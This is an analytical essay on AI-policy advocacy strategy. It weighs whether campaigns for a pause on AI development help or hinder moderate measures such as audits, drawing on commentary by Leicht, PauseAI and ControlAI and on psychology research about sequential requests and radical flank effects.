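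Elmore had come from animal advocacy, where she had seen radical and moderate groups help each other. The Humane League ran social media campaigns against Tyson Foods while the Good Food Institute celebrated Tyson's investment in a company developing meat without slaughter. More radical activists broke into farms and filmed the animals. In her experience, radicals made it easier for groups that seemed reasonable to get meetings. This is a radical flank effect, in which a more radical group raises or lowers support for moderate groups in the same cause.

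She often heard colleagues worry that blunt campaigners would spoil relations with AI companies and officials. She thought this was more likely when few people had heard of AI risk, and became less likely as more people formed their own opinions. She was also not very worried about competition for resources, because pause campaigns drew in people who, like her, had not worked on AI before. She was worried about party politics, and feared that if Donald Trump said he wanted to pause AI, his opponents would immediately start to identify with opponents of a pause.

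The anonymous researcher accepted that a harsh group can create pressure that a moderate group then uses, but expected this to work only where the right policy is fairly clear, unlike in research on controlling AI. This objection is weaker for audits and incident reports, which a moderate group can explain in a sentence.

### Leicht on guilt by association

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht, who writes on international AI policy, took up the worry about reputations that Elmore had played down. Few people outside the field know much about AI safety, so he expected visible protests to shape what officials thought the term meant. He also expected opponents to collect the movement's worst moments and use them against researchers and policy groups. These groups would find it hard to distance themselves from the movement, because the same donors were likely to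 fund both and a program that trained safety researchers had started sending people into movement-building. He accepted that radical activists can help moderates, but only while audiences see the two as clearly distinct.

He also feared that a movement would discredit existing support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws, and he thought the public opposition had impressed them because it seemed genuine. If safety donors had spent the previous year recruiting right-wing populists, supporters of the freeze could have dismissed the angry calls as astroturfing, which is paid organizing made to look spontaneous. He wrote that senior Trump administration officials were already watching where AI safety money went and readily dismissed advice they could link to its major donors.

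Only that last point is an observation rather than a prediction, and he named no officials and no measure that failed because of it. In a footnote he conceded that the harm had not occurred in the fight over state laws, because PauseAI had contributed so little compared with the campaign led by Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. His warning therefore depends on the movement becoming large enough for opponents to respond to it.

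The earlier voting example roughly shows how strong the association would have to be. In that example, a request for a pause raised the legislator's suspicion of the group asking for audits from 10% to 31%, and she voted against audits once her suspicion passed 20%. Now suppose PauseAI asks for the pause and a different group asks for the audits. Her suspicion of the second group passes 20% only if she thinks there is at least a 48% chance that the two are one operation. A shared donor might not convince her of that, but she might be convinced if the groups also shared staff and an opponent was eager to point out both connections.

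Some supporters of AI safety report the same problem without wanting PauseAI to disappear. One wrote that anyone who says "I want a pause, but I'm willing to negotiate" gives opponents an easy quotation to use as evidence that the speaker wants to destroy America's lead in technology. But the same person recalled that opponents had spread falsehoods about a moderate California bill and defeated it anyway. If opponents will call even a moderate bill extreme, keeping quiet about a pause offers less protection than it seems to.

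### Leicht on the data center moratorium

In March 2026, a week after Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the data center moratorium, Leicht argued directly against pauses in *Press Play To Continue*. He first noted that populists on the left and right had united over AI, and that Republican Senator Josh Hawley had expressed sympathy with the bill's concerns. But earlier ideas with this kind of backing, such as a cap on credit card interest, had mostly failed. He argued that moderates, who can stop almost anything in the Senate, would fear looking radical if they joined.

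He then warned pause campaigners that condemning the pause "could easily become" the usual way for lawmakers to prove their own moderation. He thought lawmakers would have no easier way to show that their own AI proposals were not hostile to technology or growth.

For someone who wants audits, though, the scenario he describes sounds fairly promising. The lawmaker attacks the moratorium to make her own AI proposal easier to pass. If she succeeds, the demand for a pause has helped a more moderate demand. It does harm only if she has nothing serious to propose, or if her attacks on the pause later make it awkward for her to vote for audits. His own essay is an example of the helpful case, because after condemning the pause he recommends transparency rules and whistleblower protections, then a supervised market for independent assessments, and finally narrow rules to fix whatever problems the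 assessors find.

He also argued that this radical flank had no friendly moderates to help. A radical group makes moderates look reasonable only if some moderates share its broad goals and want gentler means. Two Democratic senators, Mark Warner and John Fetterman, had attacked the moratorium within hours, and a recent AI proposal by a third, Elissa Slotkin, seemed to concern different problems. These reactions are the best evidence in the essay because they had actually happened. But the sample is only three senators in the first days after the bill. The bill also restricted data center construction, so their reactions are a poor test of how they would treat a pause on dangerous models.

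Friendly moderates have appeared since then. Brendan Steinhauser's response to the Sanders and Casar ban that September is almost exactly what Leicht said was missing. On the left, Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) described blocking data centers as a tempting shortcut and called for democratic oversight of how AI develops. Six sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, an audit bill, four months after the moratorium. These examples don't show that the moratorium helped the moderates, and the bill's sponsors may have ignored it entirely.

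Leicht also expected moderates to borrow the wrong parts of the radical message. Climate activists gain from almost any measure that cuts emissions, but he thought AI moderates would take up the popular fear of losing jobs and leave out catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act doesn't fit that prediction, since its suspension clause targets catastrophic risk. However, it is only one bill and hasn't passed, and others may turn out as he feared.

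His most detailed argument was about what would happen if a pause gained enough support to pass. The alliance against the freeze on state laws had only needed to agree to oppose it, but to enact a pause, its members would have to agree on a text. Campaigners worried about catastrophe would have less influence over that text than groups concerned with jobs, wealth or the environment. Politicians would want a victory before the presidential primaries, so they would pass a domestic moratorium and leave the international treaty for later. Computing power, money and researchers would then move abroad, and AI development would resume in countries where democratic voters had no say.

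Each step is plausible, but they are all forecasts, and he thought the coalition was unlikely to form fully. Karnofsky, who had considered a similar outcome in 2023, was less pessimistic. He guessed that an American moratorium on the largest training runs, with broad public support, would probably be good even before other countries joined, because it would show them how seriously the United States took the danger. The argument is about a pause that is adopted in a poor form. It gives a reason to oppose the demand, but it doesn't address whether asking for a pause and being refused makes audits harder to pass.

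He comes closest to the blocking claim near the end of the essay, where he names "hasty disruptions to the politics of AI" among the greatest threats to his plan. He feared that they would force sensible proposals to meet the standards of a presidential primary. Yet he also wrote that the transparency measures were going "pretty well" and that he felt much better about independent assessment than he had a year earlier. By then campaigners had been asking for a pause for three years. He could fairly answer that their demand had only just reached Congress, but then the damage he feared had not yet happened in March 2026. He also granted that good policy needs overreaching proposals beside it for contrast, though he wanted them to be sounder than the moratorium, less prominent and further from the political fringes.

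### What pause campaigners reply

PauseAI explained its strategy in mid-2026, when it was short of money and asking for donations. It said that experts already had good policies but legislators lacked a reason to act on them, because so few constituents asked. At a conference PauseAI held in the European Parliament, a member had told the group that she agreed but needed more public support. PauseAI would supply that support and leave most of the drafting and negotiation to other organizations. Its leaders described their real product as voters who understand catastrophic risk and could support many policies besides a pause.

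If they are right, pause supporters will still write to their representatives about audits if the pause is refused. Leicht had argued that it is difficult to move supporters from one demand to another. In his view, members of a popular movement commit themselves to a specific demand and often see a change of demand as betrayal, while transparency rules are too small to excite them. He drew a comparison with the Brexit campaign, which united people with very different reasons behind one goal and could not then lead them to another. Campaigners could find out fairly cheaply whether pause supporters would turn out for a smaller bill by asking them to contact legislators about one and counting how many do.

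Other testimony suggests that PauseAI itself may put people off more than its demand does. A sympathetic commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, was puzzled that people agreed with slowing AI down but seemed reluctant to associate with PauseAI, when the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence had won much wider support. PauseAI's international body stresses that it is separate from PauseAI US, which Elmore leads. One commenter replied that because the two share a name, praise or blame for one would affect the other, whatever their legal arrangements. Another, who objected to Elmore's personal attacks on him and others, said he would give nothing to PauseAI US while she was associated with it, and nothing to the international body while it kept the same name and understated their early links. He held this view even though he knew the two groups were separate, which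 most legislators will not know. This supports the worry about association between groups that look alike, but it is only weak evidence about whether the blame would reach a group like Fathom.

Many legislators may not have heard demands for either a pause or audits. An Australian PauseAI volunteer described a first meeting at which a politician's aide said that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. The volunteer found this hard to believe, given how worried people were in surveys. But if the aide was right, a pause campaign could hardly have turned that office against audits.

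### ControlAI in Britain

In February 2026, Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan for approaching legislators, gave the most specific account of success. He wrote that experts had warned the group not to talk to politicians about extinction, superintelligence and binding rules because these subjects were outside the Overton window. ControlAI did so anyway. In little more than a year it briefed over 150 lawmakers in the United Kingdom, and 112 supported its campaign. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates, one on the risk of extinction from AI and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. Alfour argued that most lawmakers had never heard the case, and that persuading them was the easy part once they had.

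One reader who checked the list counted 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112 legislators, about 5% of the 650 MPs. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. He looked up five of the MPs at random and found that one had given a speech about superintelligence. The others had either said nothing he could find or talked about matters such as deepfakes and data centers. He also found that 33 MPs had signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots that same month, which suggested to him that signatures against AI were not hard to collect. The debates took place in the Lords, which debates several subjects every working day.

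Alfour answered that his point was that the experts had been wrong about what politicians would listen to, and that he had not written a report on ControlAI's impact. The 112 signatures are some evidence for this narrow claim, although lawmakers who accept a briefing on AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who decline. Another commenter distinguished signing a vague statement, which may take only attention and information, from passing a law that costs companies a great deal of money. Alfour agreed that campaigners had the statements but not yet the laws, and said he wanted to lead politicians through increasingly difficult and important public steps.

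The statement warns of extinction, says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. It does not ask for a pause, and under the definitions used here its demand is moderate, though the reason it gives is alarming. The signatures suggest that an alarming reason need not put legislators off, but they don't show how a legislator would respond to a request for a pause, or to a request for audits after refusing a pause.

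ControlAI lobbies for a ban on superintelligence, yet 112 lawmakers signed its milder statement. This bears on guilt by association, since a legislator who distrusted the statement because of the group's larger aim would have hesitated to sign. However, some of the lawmakers may not have known about that aim, and a signature commits them to very little. ControlAI is well placed to run a better test. It could ask a random half of the lawmakers it meets to support a ban first and then the milder statement, ask the other half only for the statement, and compare how many in each group sign the statement.

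### The worry that small demands block a pause

Some pause campaigners argue the reverse, that lesser demands can block a pause. One of Clare's readers feared that lesser rules would convince people the danger had been dealt with, so support for a pause would fade and companies would gain influence over the regulators. When Alfour tried to raise money for ControlAI, donors kept asking why they shouldn't fund something less problematic. He believed that a decade of such choices had kept money and talent away from the plain task of telling lawmakers about the risk of extinction.

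Karnofsky was promoting company promises, the smaller measure, but he took seriously the risk that governments might treat them as sufficient and pass no law, or copy them into law and stop there. He thought the outcome would depend on public support. If support was strong, legislators would treat what the companies had already accepted as a minimum, and if it was weak, a conditional promise would still be better than nothing. He also wanted supporters of the promises to say openly that regulation would still be necessary, so that nobody could present the promises as a substitute.

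Romer and Rosenthal's result about weak first steps supports the campaigners' worry better than their anecdotes do, but it holds only while the legislator's preferences stay the same. Karnofsky was in effect betting that those preferences would shift with public opinion. Leicht's step-by-step plan relies instead on a change in what governments know. Evidence from auditors that a model was dangerous would be the best argument yet for a pause, but if they found little to worry about, a pause would become harder to win, and a campaigner who trusted the auditors should accept that.

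### Whether to ask for less than you think necessary

Alfour also saw the choice of demand as a matter of honesty. He held that people who work on AI policy and believe AI could cause human extinction are being dishonest if they don't make that belief abundantly clear, even where silence would win more votes. Elmore similarly felt it was wrong to withhold warnings from the public. A critic then accused ControlAI itself of dishonesty, saying that its earlier campaign against deepfakes had exaggerated the harm and that the campaign's real purpose had probably been to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading.

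Asking for less than you want is not deceptive in itself. Karnofsky promoted company promises while writing that he would stop frontier AI at once if the decision were his, so his position was clear to his readers. But an advocate who describes audits as ordinary safety checks while hoping no developer will ever pass them misleads legislators about the purpose of the audits, which is what they most need to know.

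Clare's original essay was closer to the second position than he apparently wanted. In it, he recommended rules that "ostensibly" aim to prevent harm, and he ended by imagining that they might stop companies from building AI systems "for a while". The next day he revised the essay in response to feedback. He dropped both phrases and said plainly that a company should not release an unusually large and surprising model if it cannot prove the model safe.

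In the voting example, a group that says it wants a halt can lose the legislator's vote. Hiding that goal would prevent the loss only if it stayed hidden, and people in AI safety have argued about strategy on public websites for years. In a summary of the 2023 debate, for instance, Alexander notes that regulators nearly stopped the construction of American nuclear plants and San Francisco housing, and that people who fear AI might welcome a regulator like that. An opponent of audits could quote the passage in a committee hearing. Clare's first version, which includes the word "ostensibly", is also still available as a podcast episode.

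## Experiments on asking for a lot first

Campaigners cannot rerun a campaign with a different opening demand, but psychologists can run a rough version of that test on individuals. They make a large request to some people and not to others, ask everyone for the same smaller favor, and count how many agree. *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance* (Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues, 1975) introduced the technique of following a large request with a smaller one, called door-in-the-face, in three experiments of this kind on students walking across an American campus.

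The experimenter asked students to work as unpaid counselors at a juvenile detention center for two hours a week, for at least two years. Everyone refused. The experimenter then asked them to take a group of young offenders on a single two-hour trip to the zoo, and half agreed. The experimenter asked other students only about the zoo trip, and 17% of them agreed.

The counseling job might simply have made the zoo trip sound easy by comparison. To check, the experimenters described both jobs to another group but asked them to do only the zoo trip, and 25% agreed. Two more experiments tested whether the same person had to make both requests, and whether asking twice was enough by itself.

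| Experiment | Large request, then the zoo trip | Zoo trip only | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 17% | 25% (heard the large request described, but nobody asked them to do it) |
| 2 | 56% | 32% | 11% (one person made the large request, and another asked about the zoo) |
| 3 | 54% | 33% | 33% (the experimenter asked first about a similar trip to a museum) |

Cialdini and colleagues concluded that the students felt they should concede something in return because the experimenter had given up the counseling request. A different person who then asked about the zoo had conceded nothing, and neither had someone who asked first about a museum and then about a zoo. Each group had only 18 to 24 students, and the 11% figure represents two people.

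If the concession is what matters, hearing other people discuss a halt to AI development should not make a legislator much more willing to support audits. The 25% in the first experiment may reflect some contrast effect, but most of the increase came from students who had refused a request themselves.

Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the original procedure in Germany and found similar rates of agreement (*Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, 2021). In *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they told readers that fundraisers and salespeople who use the technique "are using sound science to manipulate you". Legislators, who meet lobbyists every week, may be better than students at noticing the technique.

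### How large the effect is

Reviewers usually report the effect as a correlation, r, between hearing the large request first and agreeing to the smaller one. If about half the people in a study agree to the smaller request, an r of .14 means roughly 57% agree after refusing a large request and 43% agree without one. In the zoo experiments, comparing the people who refused the large request with those who heard only the zoo request gives an r between .21 and .35.

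The average effect across later studies is smaller. Daniel O'Keefe and Scott Hale reviewed the experiments in 1998 and 2001, and estimated the average at about .10 in their first review. They found that the technique worked better when the same person made both requests face to face, without a delay between them, for the same beneficiary and for a good cause.

The technique also affects what people agree to more than what they do. Thomas Feeley's team at the University at Buffalo found in 2012 that it made people more likely to say yes (r = .13), but its effect on whether they followed through was too small to distinguish from zero (r = .05). *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), which draws on more studies, gives statistically significant effects for both saying yes (.14) and following through (.08). The effect on saying yes was larger for students, so it may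 be smaller for senators.

Reviewers disagree about why asking for a lot first works. If people are returning a concession, larger concessions should work better, but O'Keefe and Hale did not find this. In *Is the Door-in-the-Face a Concession?*, Feeley, Fico and colleagues measured the size of the concession more directly, for example as the percentage by which the experimenter cut the original request, and found that larger concessions went with larger effects, with correlations from .35 to .68. Going from demanding a halt to asking for published safety plans would be a very large concession.

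The rival explanation is that people feel guilty about refusing to help and agree to the smaller request to make up for it. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* (2016) found that guilt makes people more compliant, with a correlation of .26, so it could produce an effect of the size seen in these experiments. But a legislator who believes a halt would give China the lead in AI has no reason to feel guilty about voting it down. She may not see the campaigners' retreat as a favor either, if she thinks they never had a chance of getting the halt.

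### Asking for a little first

The foot-in-the-door technique reverses the order, starting with a small request that people grant. For *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked them a few questions about household soap. Three days later they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the house and listing every household product. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of women who had received no earlier call. The rate was 33% among women who had agreed to answer but were never asked the questions, and 28% among those who had only heard the caller introduce himself.

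Freedman and Fraser then asked people to put a large, ugly sign reading "Drive Carefully" on their front lawns. Of the people nobody had approached before, 17% agreed. The rate was 76% among those asked two weeks earlier to display a small sign about safe driving. It was 47% among those first asked to sign a petition to keep California beautiful, even though that was a different task for a different cause. The second request came from a different person, who claimed to represent a different organization.

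The usual explanation is self-perception: people work out what they believe partly from what they have done. Someone who has signed a petition may start to see herself as a person who helps with public causes, and someone who has refused a request may draw the opposite conclusion. Mark Snyder and Michael Cunningham tested both ideas in *To comply or not comply* (1975). One organization made either a small or a large request, and a different organization later asked people to answer 30 questions. The share who agreed to the later request was 52% among people who had heard the small request first, 22% among those who had heard the large one, and 33% among those who had heard neither.

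On average, the two techniques are about equally strong. *Sequential‐Request Persuasive Strategies*, a 1984 meta-analysis by James Dillard, John Hunter and Michael Burgoon, found an r of .17 for foot-in-the-door and .15 for door-in-the-face, even in the best conditions. Both needed a cause that helps other people. Door-in-the-face also worked only when the second request came soon after the first, while delay made no difference to foot-in-the-door.

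Ferguson et al. (2024) pooled 217 results from 31,242 people to see whether one good deed leads to another. It reliably did so only in foot-in-the-door studies with requests to help others. But Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, found that people were less willing than the control group to agree when the same person immediately followed a small request with a larger one. Guadagno, Asher and colleagues (2001), in *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No*, also found that granting a small request made some people more likely to refuse the next.

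The foot-in-the-door effect offers one answer to Romer and Rosenthal's warning about weak first steps. In the earlier example, a law requiring safety plans left audits just beyond what the legislator would accept. If voting for that law makes her think of herself as someone who regulates AI, and her ideal rises from 3 to 3.5, her limit rises from 4 to 5 and audits pass. None of these experiments measured whether a vote in a legislature changes anyone's ideal by that much.

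A legislator's reason for agreeing to a small first request also matters. Dillard and colleagues found that the foot-in-the-door effect depended on whether people received an incentive for granting the first request. This fits self-perception theory, since people who are paid to help can attribute their help to the payment. A legislator who accepts safety plans in exchange for overriding state laws can similarly attribute her vote to the trade. Opponents may also refuse the small request because they expect larger ones to follow. A psychology textbook from W. W. Norton uses the foot-in-the-door technique to explain why politicians oppose harmless bills as the start of a slippery slope.

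### First offers in negotiations

In bargaining experiments, an ambitious first offer often gets a better deal because it acts as an anchor, a number that pulls later judgments towards it. In *First Offers as Anchors* (2001), Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler had people negotiate prices in exercises such as the sale of a pharmaceutical plant. The plant sold for more when the seller made the first offer than when the buyer did. The advantage of going first disappeared when the person receiving the offer concentrated on their own target or on the worst deal the other side would accept.

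Anchoring therefore works best when both sides want a deal, the right number is uncertain, and the person hearing the offer has not prepared. These conditions fit some parts of a bill better than they fit the choice between a halt and an audit. Suppose a committee has already decided to require incident reports and now must set a deadline. A campaigner who asks for 24 hours may get three days, whereas asking for a week would have led to two weeks. An industry lobbyist can use the same technique by suggesting 60 days first.

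An extreme offer can also end the talks. Martin Schweinsberg and colleagues (2012), in *Starting High and Ending with Nothing*, found that such offers offended the people who received them and made some walk away without a deal. Negotiators with little power were more likely to walk away than powerful ones. Galinsky and Mussweiler's result applies to the price if there is a deal, so an opening demand can improve the terms and still be a mistake if it makes a breakdown too likely.

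The finding on power counts against the blocking claim, although the result otherwise looks like good evidence for it. A legislator has far more power over an AI bill than the campaigners who visit her, so she resembles the negotiators who stayed. But unlike them, she doesn't need a deal, so if the group offends her, she can refuse to meet it again and lose very little. The group is more likely to lose access to her office than to hurt the chances of audits. Audits would suffer only if the group had been going to ask for them, or if she blamed others who did.

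### When a small measure displaces a large one

Experiments on climate policy give some backing to the fear that lesser rules could reduce support for a pause. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax*, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) asked people whether they would introduce a carbon tax. Some could also choose a "nudge" that enrolled households in green electricity unless they opted out. People could choose both, so the nudge gave them no logical reason to reject the tax, but support for the tax fell when the nudge was available. The pattern held over six experiments, including one with people involved in making policy.

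Hagmann and colleagues thought the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. When they told participants how little the nudge would achieve, it no longer reduced support for the tax, and people still liked the nudge. Seth Werfel had found a similar effect in Japan in 2017. People who had just gone through a checklist of their own energy-saving habits became less willing to support a higher tax on carbon emissions.

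In AI policy, published safety plans could have the same effect as the nudge. They place little burden on developers, and a legislator who believes they deal with the danger may see no need for audits, let alone a halt. Unlike the effect that Romer and Rosenthal described, this could happen before any safety-plan law had passed. The remedy that worked in the experiments was to say openly that the nudge was not enough, and Karnofsky recommended saying the same about company promises.

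The evidence is limited because participants compared two policies in a single sitting, heard no campaign for either, and mostly had no stake in the result. The foot-in-the-door effect predicts the opposite, that a small step will lead to a larger one. The difference may depend on what people take the small step to mean. People who sign a petition learn that they care about the cause, while being offered an easy remedy teaches them that the problem has an easy remedy. Campaigners who win safety plans are more likely to build support for a larger step if they describe the plans as a first look at a serious danger than if they announce that AI is now safe.

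### What changes in a legislature

**Who asks.** PauseAI asks for a halt and Fathom asks for audits, so the closest laboratory experiments are the two in which different people made the large and small requests. In both, fewer people agreed to the small request after hearing the large one than when there was no earlier request (11% against 32% in the zoo experiment, and 22% against 33% in Snyder and Cunningham's). Having different askers therefore removes the benefit of door-in-the-face and may reverse it. The evidence for a reversal is weak because the zoo groups were so small, and because students who had just refused one stranger may simply have been tired of requests from strangers. Separate experiments have looked at movements with a radical and a moderate group, but in those people judge the groups rather than answer their requests.

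**Delay.** In a 1975 field experiment, Cann et al. got people to refuse a large request and then made a moderate one, either immediately or 7 to 10 days later. The refusal made people more willing to agree to the moderate request if it came immediately, but less willing if it came after the delay. About a week was enough to reverse the effect, and legislation takes much longer. The FRONTIER Act came months after the data center moratorium and years after the open letter. Door-in-the-face could still work within a single meeting, if a lobbyist asks for a halt, is refused, and then asks for audits.

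The delayed result comes closest in this research to directly supporting the blocking claim, but it comes from one experiment, and the reviews suggest only that the benefit fades with time. The effect also requires the person to have refused the first request, and most members of Congress had never voted on a pause by the time the audit bill appeared. A roll-call vote on the superintelligence ban would give members who voted no a refusal to stay consistent with.

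Nobody told the students that the zoo trip was a trick to get them to commit to two years at the detention center. An industry lobbyist can tell legislators that audits are a trick to get a halt. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) reviewed experiments in which people were warned that someone would try to persuade them. If the subject mattered to them and the consequences were near, they strengthened their existing views and resisted the appeal. On subjects that involved them less, a warning alone tended to move them towards agreement before they heard the appeal. An opponent's warning should therefore weaken door-in-the-face most among legislators who already care about AI, and it could reverse the effect if they come to see the retreat as a maneuver. It would also weaken foot-in-the-door, since a small first request is even easier to describe as a trick.

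The students answered one person on a walkway, whereas legislators often refuse in front of colleagues, reporters and donors. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard found in 1955 that people who had written down and signed their judgments gave in less to a group that disagreed with them. A public speech against a pause is probably a stronger commitment than a signature on a form. A legislator may also defend her vote with a principle, such as the freedom to innovate, that applies to audits as well. *Popular 'Door-in-the-Face' Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (UT Austin News, 2013) describes research in which the technique could backfire among people who were thinking abstractly. An audience is therefore likely to weaken the experimental result, and to reverse it if the legislator's stated reason for refusing applies to both a pause and audits. If she said only that a pause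 went too far, she can still support audits without contradicting herself.

Leicht expected volunteers to see a softer demand as a betrayal. If they do, their group may have to keep demanding a halt in public, and it will not have made a concession that legislators would feel obliged to return.

Any sense of owing the campaigners something should influence legislators less than it influenced the students asked to go on the zoo trip. A student who agrees gives up her own afternoon, while a legislator who votes for audits imposes costs on companies and has to explain the vote at home, so she also has to weigh what her voters, party and donors want. The gap between agreeing to do something and doing it matters here too, since signatures like those ControlAI collected are closer to a student's promise to go on the trip than to actually going.

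Answering to voters weakens the psychological effect on legislators, but it doesn't necessarily make audits less likely to pass. A legislator could still condemn the demand for a halt to make her own audit bill look moderate, as Leicht described. It wouldn't matter who had asked for the halt, how long ago, or whether she felt obliged to them.

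## Experiments and polls on radical and moderate demands

The radical flank effect is positive when a radical group increases support for moderates in the same cause, and negative when it reduces that support. Unlike door-in-the-face, it doesn't depend on anyone having refused a request. Herbert Haines, the first sociologist to study the effect systematically, treats radicalism in *Radical Flank Effects* as a judgment outsiders make, based on how legitimate they find a group's objectives, rhetoric and tactics. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, so if people find it radical, the main reason is probably what it asks for. Most research on radical flanks, though, is about groups that broke windows or blocked roads.

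### Donations to civil rights groups

In his 1988 book *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream*, Haines tested the popular belief that militant activists had driven white supporters away from the civil rights movement. He measured support by the outside income that seven organizations received from foundations, companies, churches, unions, governments and individual donors from 1952 to 1970. The organizations ranged from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee.

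The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957 on, and the movement's total income grew dramatically in the 1960s. After 1965, the two most radical organizations in the sample generally received less. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped to increase the moderates' income. He also pointed to the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which Congress passed during a racial crisis and which met longstanding demands of moderate groups.

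The data are weak. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, pointed out that 46% of the income figures were estimates or missing. Haines also credited the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims with making moderates more acceptable, but he had no income figures for either group. Even with complete figures, the cause would be uncertain, because donors may have responded to events that had little to do with the radicals. The radicals also differed from the moderates in aims and methods, so the donations can't show which difference mattered.

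### Radical aims and radical tactics

The difference between aims and tactics is crucial for a pause campaign that stays within the law. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the two separately in online experiments on animal rights (1,116 people) and climate (1,656 people). Participants read about one group and then about a second, moderate group. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics independently, creating four versions, and described the moderate group the same way to everyone.

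In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. The group either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. In the animal rights experiment, the radical aim was to stop people from eating any animals, and the extreme tactics included blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks with blood and entrails.

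| First group | Support for the moderate animal rights group (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aim, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical aim, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate aim, extreme tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aim, extreme tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Averaged over both aims, extreme tactics raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second. They also made people slightly more willing to attend the moderate climate group's events or sign its petitions. A radical aim had no statistically significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. It did make people identify somewhat more with the moderate animal rights group, but that effect did not appear in the climate experiment.

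PauseAI most resembles the peaceful group with a radical aim. The moderate climate group scored 1.8 points higher alongside that group than alongside one that was moderate in every way. If the four versions went to roughly equal numbers of people, the true difference could plausibly range from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 5 or 6. Pause campaigners therefore can't count on making groups that ask for audits more popular, but this result gives critics little reason to expect a large drop in those groups' popularity.

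In the animal rights experiment, the radical aim did reduce support for the group that held it, from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the drop that extreme tactics caused. This is a problem for an organization like the Future of Life Institute, which makes both pause demands and moderate ones. If people like it less because it wants a pause, it will still be less popular when it asks for audits.

Simpson and colleagues suspected that tactics mattered more because the public trusts actions more than mission statements. That explanation may not apply to legislators, who have to vote on demands. A bill to ban superintelligence is much more concrete to them than a paragraph about a group's goals is to someone taking a survey.

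The experiments also made it easy to tell the groups apart. Participants read about them one after the other, which encourages contrast, and nobody claimed that the moderates were secretly working with the radicals. Leicht expects opponents of AI rules to make that claim. Simpson and colleagues thought that if the public believed it, the benefit to moderates could shrink or even become a loss. The benefit also requires a moderate group that shares the radicals' cause, which Leicht thought AI lacked.

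Other experiments have found less consistent gains for moderates. Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support* describes two in which the radicals turned violent. In the first, with 485 people in Britain, a peaceful group campaigning for plant-based food won more support when a second group was violent than when both were peaceful. In the second, with 455 Americans, a peaceful group campaigning against fracking made no significant gain. People who sympathized with the cause supported a violent group less when the other group was peaceful than when both were violent.

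### Protests against oil in Britain

In November 2022 activists from Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, climbed onto gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and disrupted traffic for a week. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, commissioned YouGov surveys of the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. It rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil, which is consistent with a positive radical flank effect.

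Support for climate policies rose overall, but Social Change Lab attributed this mostly to news of a UN climate summit that overlapped with the protests. Support did not rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil, and there was a faint sign that it fell among them. There were also weak signs of polarization, with support falling among people who had never felt close to Friends of the Earth and rising among those who had.

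An audit campaign has reason to be wary of this result, because a pause campaign might make Fathom more popular without increasing support for audits, which are what legislators vote on. However, exposure to Just Stop Oil was not random, and people who heard more about it that week may simply have followed environmental news more closely. The first survey also put the two groups side by side, which may have sharpened the contrast between them.

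*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, a later study by Vandeweerdt, did assign people at random. Its results are preliminary. The researchers collected every mainstream British news article about a disruptive environmental protest over two years and picked 100 at random, favoring those with more readers. They showed one article each to 2,573 people and compared them with 649 people who had read none.

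The articles raised the share of readers who named the environment as one of the country's top problems by 13 percentage points, from a baseline of 13%. Support for three environmental policies, such as ending sales of new petrol and diesel vehicles by 2035, rose by 3 points from 47%. But the share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5 points from 54%. The comparison group read nothing, so some of the rise in concern might have occurred with any article about the environment, such as one about a flood.

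### How a movement can lose support while its moderates gain

These results and earlier experiments that seem to contradict them can all be true, because they measure support for different things. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), which Simpson and colleagues cite, found that extreme protest reduces popular support for the movement behind it. People can turn against the protesters and become more supportive of a moderate group with the same cause, without changing their opinion of the policy.

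A poll that asks about "the movement" can show support falling even when its moderate groups have become more popular, because some people will think of the radicals and others of the moderates. Suppose 40% of the public supports a radical group and 50% supports a moderate one. After a violent protest, support for the radicals falls to 20% and support for the moderates rises to 53%. If respondents divide evenly between thinking of the radicals and the moderates, support for the movement falls from 45% to 36.5%.

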